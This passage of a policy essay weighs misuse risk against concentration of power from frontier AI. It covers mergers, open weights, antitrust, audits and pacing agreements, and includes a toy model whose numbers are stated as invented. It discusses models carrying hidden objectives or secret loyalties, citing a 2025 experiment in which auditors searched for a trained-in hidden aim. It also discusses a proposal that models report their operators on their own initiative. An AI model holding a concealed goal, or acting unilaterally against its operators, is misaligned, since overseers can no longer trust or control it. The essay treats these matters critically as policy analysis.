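However, a merger would create the exclusive access that Forethought lists among the main risk factors for a coup. It would also make it easier for an elected leader to join forces with an AI company, one of the two largest routes in the 23 per cent estimate. At present, a president who wanted improper help would have to find a willing company, and rival companies' models could still expose or resist what it did. After a merger, the president would need to control only one organisation.

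How much this matters depends on how large an advantage the most advanced AI gives its owner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists possible outcomes once somebody builds artificial general intelligence. One is "not much", because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In that case a merger would reduce racing while concentrating fairly little power. If AI instead improves very quickly once it can do its own research, a merged project could leave everybody else far behind.

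A merger of American laboratories wouldn't stop the race with China, and might speed it up, because the Chinese government could see a single national project as a weapons programme. Basu wants the United States to seek a global agreement with China, but he thinks there is no reason to go at full speed even if that fails. A merger would end the race only if it included Chinese developers, but it would then remove the last strong rival to whoever ran it.

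Basu adds a historical argument for having more than one holder of frontier AI. The only use of atomic bombs in war came while the United States had a monopoly on them. Restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had acquired the bomb, and he suggests that the same may apply to AI. The example is weak evidence, because the United States kept its monopoly for four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki without using the bomb again, and the two superpowers later came close to nuclear war over Cuba.

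Nuclear restraint also depends on deterrence, which requires each side to know who attacked it and to be able to strike back. A government can deter another government this way, but not a small group that releases a pathogen anonymously. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if thousands of organisations had them. This history is evidence for having a few holders rather than one, but not for having a great many.

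The Delphi study suggests that developers might be able to race less without merging. Its panel put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers at about 17 per cent with no new measures and 7 per cent with pragmatic ones, one of the largest reductions for any risk. The researchers warn that such reductions may partly reflect how high the risk started.

Competition law is one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that in September Amodei said companies couldn't coordinate a slower pace without an antitrust exemption from the US government. Altman replied that each company could start on its own, and that they would need the government's help mainly with international coordination. Acting alone avoids the legal problem, but the prisoner's dilemma remains because a company that slows down could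 fall behind those that don't.

Altman's preferred ending would address the dilemma by giving an inspectorate authority over companies that remain separate. The inspectorate couldn't use the models for its own ends, as a merged laboratory could, but it could block any of the models. In September, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recognized this difficulty when he backed a slowdown on the condition that a handful of entities couldn't control the mechanism and that it represented many countries and fields.

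OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they expect to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The companies would stay separate, so it looks more like a private version of the inspectorate than a reduced version of the merger plan, which is what Infobae calls it. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. They have commercial reasons to object, but their objection is serious because companies that write safety standards together can write them to suit themselves.

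### A toy model

A small model shows how these arguments pull against each other. All its numbers are invented. Suppose N organisations hold a dangerous capability, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a misuse disaster over some fixed period. There is also a chance of unchecked abuse, in which a holder uses the capability to seize lasting power. That chance is 20 per cent with one holder, 4 per cent with five, and zero with fifty, because other holders can resist. If m is the chance of misuse per holder, a is the chance of unchecked abuse, and all the events are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

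1 − (1 − m)^N × (1 − a)

With five holders, for example, (1 − m)^N is 0.99^5, or about 0.951. Multiplying by 0.96 gives 0.913, so the total risk is about 9 per cent. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a lower probability of misuse per holder.

| Holders | Unchecked abuse | Total risk if m = 1% | Total risk if m = 0.1% | Total risk if m = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
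| 5 | 4% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

When m is 1 per cent, five holders are much safer than one or fifty. At 0.1 per cent, the risk with fifty holders falls to about 5 per cent, almost the same as with five holders. At 0.01 per cent, fifty holders is clearly the best choice.

Of these three options, a single holder is safest only if m is above about 4.5 per cent, and fifty holders are safest only if m is below about 0.09 per cent. Two people who agree on how dangerous a monopoly is could therefore still want opposite policies, if their estimates of the chance that each holder causes a disaster differ by a factor of a hundred. Nobody has measured m for any frontier capability.

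The chance of at least one misuse disaster depends heavily on the assumption that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is useful for making weapons. If it is, each holder has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and if it isn't, none of them can. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster among fifty holders falls from 39 to about 32 per cent, because every holder's risk depends on whether the same model is useful for weapons. The average number of disasters stays the same, so if one happens, others are more likely to happen too.

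The two kinds of disaster can also cause each other. After a devastating attack, a frightened public might let the government restrict the capability to one trusted holder. Abuse that is impossible in the model with fifty holders would then become possible. The Delphi researchers likewise caution that their estimates don't give the probability of at least one catastrophe, since catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

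The model also uses the same N for both risks, which is often wrong. A company that serves a closed AI model to a billion people counts as one holder for the risk that it abuses its position, but any of its billion users might misuse the AI. If a president can command fifty companies, they are still fifty potential sources of misuse, but they protect against abuse by that president no better than one company would. With m at 1 per cent and abuse at 20 per cent, the total risk in that case is about 52 per cent, higher than any total in the table. Most of the 23 per cent estimate involves heads of government, so counting companies may miss the larger part of the problem.

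### How bad and for how long

The toy model counts a misuse disaster and a seizure of lasting power as one disaster each, but history gives some reason to treat them differently. Unchecked governments have so far done far more harm than small groups of criminals or terrorists. The deadliest terrorist attacks on record, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, partly because officials who were afraid to contradict the plan exaggerated harvests. However, people who worry about misuse expect AI to change this pattern by giving small groups destructive power that only states had before.

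Misuse and concentration of power also differ in how well people can recover from them. A company can restore its systems after a cyberattack, and a country can find out what went wrong in an epidemic and prepare for the next one. Deaths are permanent, and a pathogen that killed everyone would be as irreversible as any tyranny. But most attacks leave courts, elections and scientists in place to help with recovery, whereas a ruler who has removed every check on his power leaves no means of correcting his mistakes.

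Dictatorships have often ended because people stopped obeying. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces didn't fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Other regimes have fallen to foreign armies or broken up after the ruler died. AI could make each of these endings less likely. Obedient machines would fire if ordered to, a ruler whose country was far ahead of every other would have no foreign army to fear, and AI systems might go on enforcing his orders after his death.

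*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* therefore predicts that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. Like the 23 per cent estimate, this prediction assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. No regime has had such systems, so the prediction can't be tested against history. Even without such AI, though, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

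A small fall in a regime's yearly chance of losing power can greatly extend its rule. If that chance is constant, the regime's expected time in power, in years, is one divided by the chance, so a 5 per cent chance gives an average of 20 years and a 0.5 per cent chance gives 200. AI that cut the chance to a tenth would therefore multiply the expected harm by about ten, even if the regime treated people no worse in any given year.

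People can also permanently lose power without any ruler taking it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence from gradual disempowerment as "effectively irreversible", because each institution people might use to reverse it is under the same pressure. Removing any one person would not end the problem. But the process would give people years to notice and object, which a coup or an engineered pathogen might not.

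How long a harm lasts can change the answer in the toy model. Suppose one lasting tyranny is as bad as k misuse disasters, and m is again 1 per cent. Fifty holders cause 0.5 misuse disasters on average, so their expected harm is 0.5. Five holders cause 0.05 misuse disasters on average and have a 4 per cent chance of producing a tyranny, so their expected harm is 0.05 + 0.04k. Fifty holders are the better choice once k is above about 11. The Delphi researchers suggested that lock-in might compare with 100 million deaths, against one million for other catastrophes, which would make k about 100. But an engineered pandemic could also kill 100 million people, which would reduce k to 1 and make five holders the better choice again.

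Irreversibility also affects how quickly people should act on either risk. Starting with a few users and adding more, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a much weaker precaution if the first users become powerful enough to keep others out. Limited access remains reversible only while courts, legislators or rivals can still force the holders to widen it. A government that waits for proof that a holder has become too powerful may no longer be able to act when it gets that proof.

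## Measures against concentration and what they do to misuse risk

People who want to prevent dangerous concentrations of power can spread AI more widely, share it with selected institutions, or restrain those who already have it. Spreading AI more widely usually makes misuse easier. Restraining those who have it often reduces both risks, but only if someone can enforce the restraints against a powerful company or government.

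### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights loosens control over use access more than any other measure does. A company can rewrite its terms, and a government can order it to cut off its customers, as the US government did in June 2026, but neither can easily take back a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. Nobody has what Pettit calls standby control over that copy. The strongest argument for open weights is that they protect users even when courts, regulators and companies all fail them.

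Open weights protect only partly against concentration of power, because people who have the weights still need chips and depend on the developer for the next version. Open weights therefore weaken control over existing models much more than control over who trains future ones.

The permanence of a release protects users but also makes it dangerous, because users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and the developer can't recall the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems a stronger safeguard. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that small models trained without certain texts on biological threats resisted a good deal of later training on such texts. But the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is also much harder for hacking, since ordinary programming requires much of the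 same knowledge.

The first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability adds the most misuse risk, and a second of similar ability adds little because attackers can already download the first. A developer could withhold a model's weights until defenders had fixed the worst flaws, but at the pace of patching under Project Glasswing, that would take much longer than the roughly four months that open models lag behind closed ones.

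Closed developers have an interest in this debate. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Such a crackdown would not affect existing open models, but it would slow any open developer that trains on closed models' answers.

### Public computing and the research commons

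Governments can also pay for computing power for researchers outside the frontier companies. This mainly reduces the companies' control over the research agenda. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. That is about $430 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI committed to spend on computing in 2026. The full $2.6 billion would pay for one training run at the estimated $1.8 billion, leaving about $800 million for experiments. The government began with a pilot in 2024, which relied partly on computing power and models that AI companies donated.

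Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI was probably using about 320 times as much computing power by the end of that year.

Konwinski would build his commons with public investment, philanthropy and contributions from companies. He thinks having less money than the largest companies could even help, by pushing researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. This is plausible for work on how models learn, but researchers with less money would struggle to study problems that first appear in the largest models. If companies supplied much of the computing power, they could also withdraw it when they disliked the results.

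The effect on misuse depends on what the commons publishes. Papers about flaws in existing models add little risk, but publishing near-frontier weights would create all the risks of open release. If the commons kept the weights and vetted its users, it would be another gatekeeper and another target for theft. Access for thousands of researchers at different universities would be harder to secure than access for one company's staff. However, because the commons would sell nothing, it would have less reason than a company to exclude competitors.

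### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, force a company to sell a business or make it deal fairly with rivals. Corrigan (2025) argues in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* that the large technology companies are using their computing infrastructure to gain stakes in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The same large companies also control the phones, browsers and online marketplaces through which start-ups reach users.

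A judge had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and when Corrigan wrote, the Justice Department was asking the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share valuable data with rivals. Corrigan hoped this would stop Google from extending the monopoly into AI. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale, though he required Google to share some of its search data. The department had filed the case in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, so antitrust litigation is a slow way to restrain a market that changes every few months.

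Earlier remedies went further. In a 2025 speech, Gail Slater, then the government's chief antitrust official, argued that open markets would serve the United States better than national champions. One of her examples, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025), was a 1956 settlement that left the telephone company AT&T intact but restricted its conduct and required it to license its existing patents free of charge. Slater credits the settlement with seeding Silicon Valley.

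An order like that would raise the risk of misuse if it made a developer license the weights of a dangerous model. Other remedies would not; for example, if a court made Amazon and Alphabet sell their shares in Anthropic, the two companies would lose influence over an apparent rival, but nobody new would gain a dangerous model.

Rules on access to computing power could increase misuse risk, depending on how they are written. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity. Another panelist, Chris Lewis of the campaign group Public Knowledge, wanted to apply old telephone rules, such as open access, to AI. If cloud companies had to rent chips to everyone on equal terms, newcomers could train models more easily,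 but so could criminals, unless the rule let the companies check customers and refuse suspicious ones.

### Sharing with chosen institutions

Forethought rejects a choice between one holder and everybody. Its authors recommend giving a dangerous capability to several institutions that can check one another, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and different branches of government, while several parties monitor its use. Who should have it depends on the capability:

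- Skill in political strategy should be public where possible. Otherwise it should go to staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- Cyber skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- Skill in AI research should go to employees and auditors, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty which others lack the tools to find.
- Military skills should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

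In the toy model with a 1 per cent chance of misuse per holder, going from one holder to five cut the total risk from 21 to 9 per cent. The risk would be lower still if the holders were trustworthy. But they must be independent of one another, which five agencies under the same president would not be. Forethought also warns that sharing a model achieves little if only one party has the computing power to get the best results from it, so a legislature would need a large computing budget as well as access to the model.

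Outside evaluators such as METR have had access to some frontier models, but usually only for testing and for a limited period. No frontier developer is known to give a legislature or an opposition party the same ongoing access its executives have.

Developers could also make restricted releases fairer by publishing who qualifies, giving reasons for refusals and letting an independent panel hear appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their criteria but have not announced such a panel. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, ten of them fronts for attackers, and reviewers wrongly turn away 200 honest applicants and let in one attacker. If an appeals panel then admits 150 of the 200 and, by mistake, a second attacker, there are 150 more defenders but twice as many attackers with access. This is probably worthwhile if the developer monitors use closely and can withdraw access quickly,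 but it isn't if one attacker could cause a pandemic.

### Buying from several suppliers

If an army buys all its AI from one company, a single secret loyalty could compromise all of it. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use several suppliers, and that those suppliers use AI from different developers to design their products. Otherwise, one developer's compromised AI could corrupt every supplier's products.

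With three equal suppliers, someone who compromised one of them would control a third of the machines. Davidson thought a plotter might succeed with only 10 per cent if the rest did nothing, so even ten equal suppliers might not be enough. The other suppliers' systems would have to resist, and someone would need the authority to order them to. Forethought's other suggestions include limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command and fitting the weapons with simple off-switches that don't rely on the AI's judgment.

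With more suppliers, more companies hold copies of military models, which gives thieves more opportunities. The added risk is small compared with that of public release, because each supplier would still have to meet military security rules.

Having several suppliers does little to restrain the government that buys from them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the pressure the Pentagon had put on Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If all three companies had held out, they would have restrained the Pentagon, but only by forming a bloc that could overrule an elected government.

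### Checking the people inside

An audit for secret loyalties checks a model for hidden aims. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and that code's change history. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors need much of this access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A company head with expert AI engineers could presumably hide a real loyalty better than the researchers hid their artificial one.

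An audit that reduces concentration of power might also reveal tampering by a foreign spy or a criminal, so it reduces misuse too. Its main drawback is that more people see the weights and could leak them.

Internal security can make secret loyalties harder to create. Forethought suggests that separate teams handle each stage of training, that several people review all the code, and that the company record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that later changes can be detected. These precautions also make theft harder. However, researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could remove a safeguard, a problem to which Forethought has no complete answer.

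The precautions also have to work against the most senior executives, and current practice is weak in this respect. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to model weights, but its standard explicitly did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

Employees may be the first to notice a plot. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports and to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model might not have clear protection. Legislators could fix this without making misuse easier, as long as the reports went to people cleared to read them.

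Forethought proposes that companies disclose much more, including what their unreleased models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. Legislators from all major parties would see this information even when the public can't. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This is riskier than disclosure, because a model that reports its operators on its own initiative could raise false alarms, and the operators would have less control over it.

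### Rules written into the models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things the model must never do, including helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or societal control. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic itself, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in 2025, is less direct about seizures of power, but it rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

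If a model reliably follows such rules, it will refuse both a terrorist and a president, which lowers both risks. But a plot may consist of requests that are each lawful, such as drafting a legal opinion or planning a lobbying campaign. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records and look for patterns across many sessions, taking account of the user's official duties. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so an executive could use a specialised model with different rules.

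Vague rules create another difficulty, because a model could resolve an unclear case according to what the people who wrote them intended. Forethought considers this dangerous because the writers might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text, and those intentions would then secretly govern the model.

### Who enforces the rules?

Anthropic can instruct Claude to refuse Anthropic's own requests, but it could also train a version that obeys. Publishing the rules still helps, because to break them the company would have to change them openly or deceive its staff and customers, and American law forbids deceptive claims about products. The legal threat is much weaker for a private model that only a few executives use. To enforce the rules there, somebody outside the company would need both the access to discover a violation and the power to act on it.

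On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord commits them to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The risks listed are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack systems in unintended ways, but not concentrated power. Auditors might still discover some abuses of power while looking for other things.

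The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. The journalist Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei, who signed, called the accord only "a start". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Even an independent board committee may be weak against a founder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors.

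Outside evaluators have interests as well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has softened its findings. The Accenture contract is worth about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3 per cent of the firm's revenue, so Accenture could survive losing it, but the managers responsible for the contract may still want to keep it. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but the United States created a public body to inspect those auditors after Enron collapsed, and AI evaluation has no equivalent body.

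### When oversight strengthens the government

Governments are the obvious bodies to restrain AI companies, but doing so also gives their officials more power. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order on early access to new models gives the National Security Agency a central role. The agency is well qualified to judge whether a model can hack, so its involvement should help against misuse. But it is also the country's main electronic spying agency, and it could learn what a new model can break into before the public has any defence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

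Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that each can check the other. Trump, by contrast, said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If the president picked all ten members, they would probably do little to restrain him.

Forethought would avoid a single national AI project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government built one anyway, Forethought would want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to be allowed to sell access to its models.

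### Agreements to slow down

Slowing AI development would give defenders more time to fix flaws, which should reduce misuse, but it could also protect the companies already in front. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary. Their central request was for "technical and governance tools", which leaves open who would decide when to use them.

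Amodei's September essay makes a more specific proposal, with three steps, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, much as government supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, for instance on training computation or on using AI to improve AI. Finally, countries would coordinate worldwide, with inspections. The evaluators could help limit concentration of power, since they might notice executives abusing a model. But the proposal is meant to help safety keep pace with capability, and none of the steps limits the power of a company that passes its checks.

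Agreements of the second kind may be illegal. American courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as unlawful whatever its motive. They weigh benefits against harms only when the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies that promised to slow down together very differently from companies that shared safety research but set their own timetables. Amodei acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

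That request met wide opposition. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A waiver would also give the government leverage over the companies if officials could withdraw it at will.

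Smaller developers have the most to lose from a freeze or slowdown in AI development. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of a few companies. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal deal to slow down.

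Bellamy is right about a freeze that stops everybody at once, but a limit that applied only at a certain level of capability could do the opposite. If the leaders had to stop there for six months, a developer six months behind could keep working and would catch up. The cost of getting past the limit may be a bigger obstacle for smaller developers. If it required an evaluation as expensive as Anthropic's reported contract, the $200 million a year would be 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's computing budget, but twice the sum with which Konwinski founded the Laude Institute. Any limit would also have to cover internal use, or the delay would only widen the leaders' private advantage.

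Developers can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options such as testing one another's models, reporting incidents and sharing computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers take part. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even harmless cooperation. A legal exemption limited to these activities would reduce misuse and give the largest companies much less chance to shut others out.

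### Sorting the measures

The table assumes that each measure works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Measure | Effect on concentration | Effect on misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Limit insiders' hidden control | Also find tampering by outsiders | Lowers both |
| Security against insiders | Limits what executives can do alone | Makes theft harder | Lowers both |
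| Whistleblower protection and disclosure of internal use | Expose hidden abuse | Expose careless safeguards | Lowers both if sensitive details stay confidential |
| Model rules against seizing power | Restrain owners and governments | Restrain other users | Lowers both if an outsider can enforce them |
| Safety cooperation with no limits on output | Helps smaller developers take part | Improves safeguards | Lowers both |
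| Forced sale of stakes in rival developers | Reduces influence over competitors | Almost none | Lowers concentration at little cost |
| Open-weight release | Greatly widens use access | Raises it permanently | Trades more misuse for less concentration |
| Research commons that publishes its weights | Widens control of the research agenda | Raises it | Trades more misuse for less concentration |
| Open access to cloud computing | Widens training access | Raises it unless suppliers screen customers | Trades more misuse for less concentration |
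| Sharing with several institutions, or appeals | Widens use access to vetted groups | Raises it slightly | Trades a little misuse for less concentration |
| Several suppliers for critical systems | Reduces dependence on one company | Raises it slightly | Trades a little misuse for less concentration |
| Oversight by the executive branch alone | Restrains companies but strengthens the government | Lowers it | Trades more government power for less misuse |
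| Agreement to freeze development | Protects the leading companies | Lowers it while the freeze lasts | Trades more concentration for less misuse |
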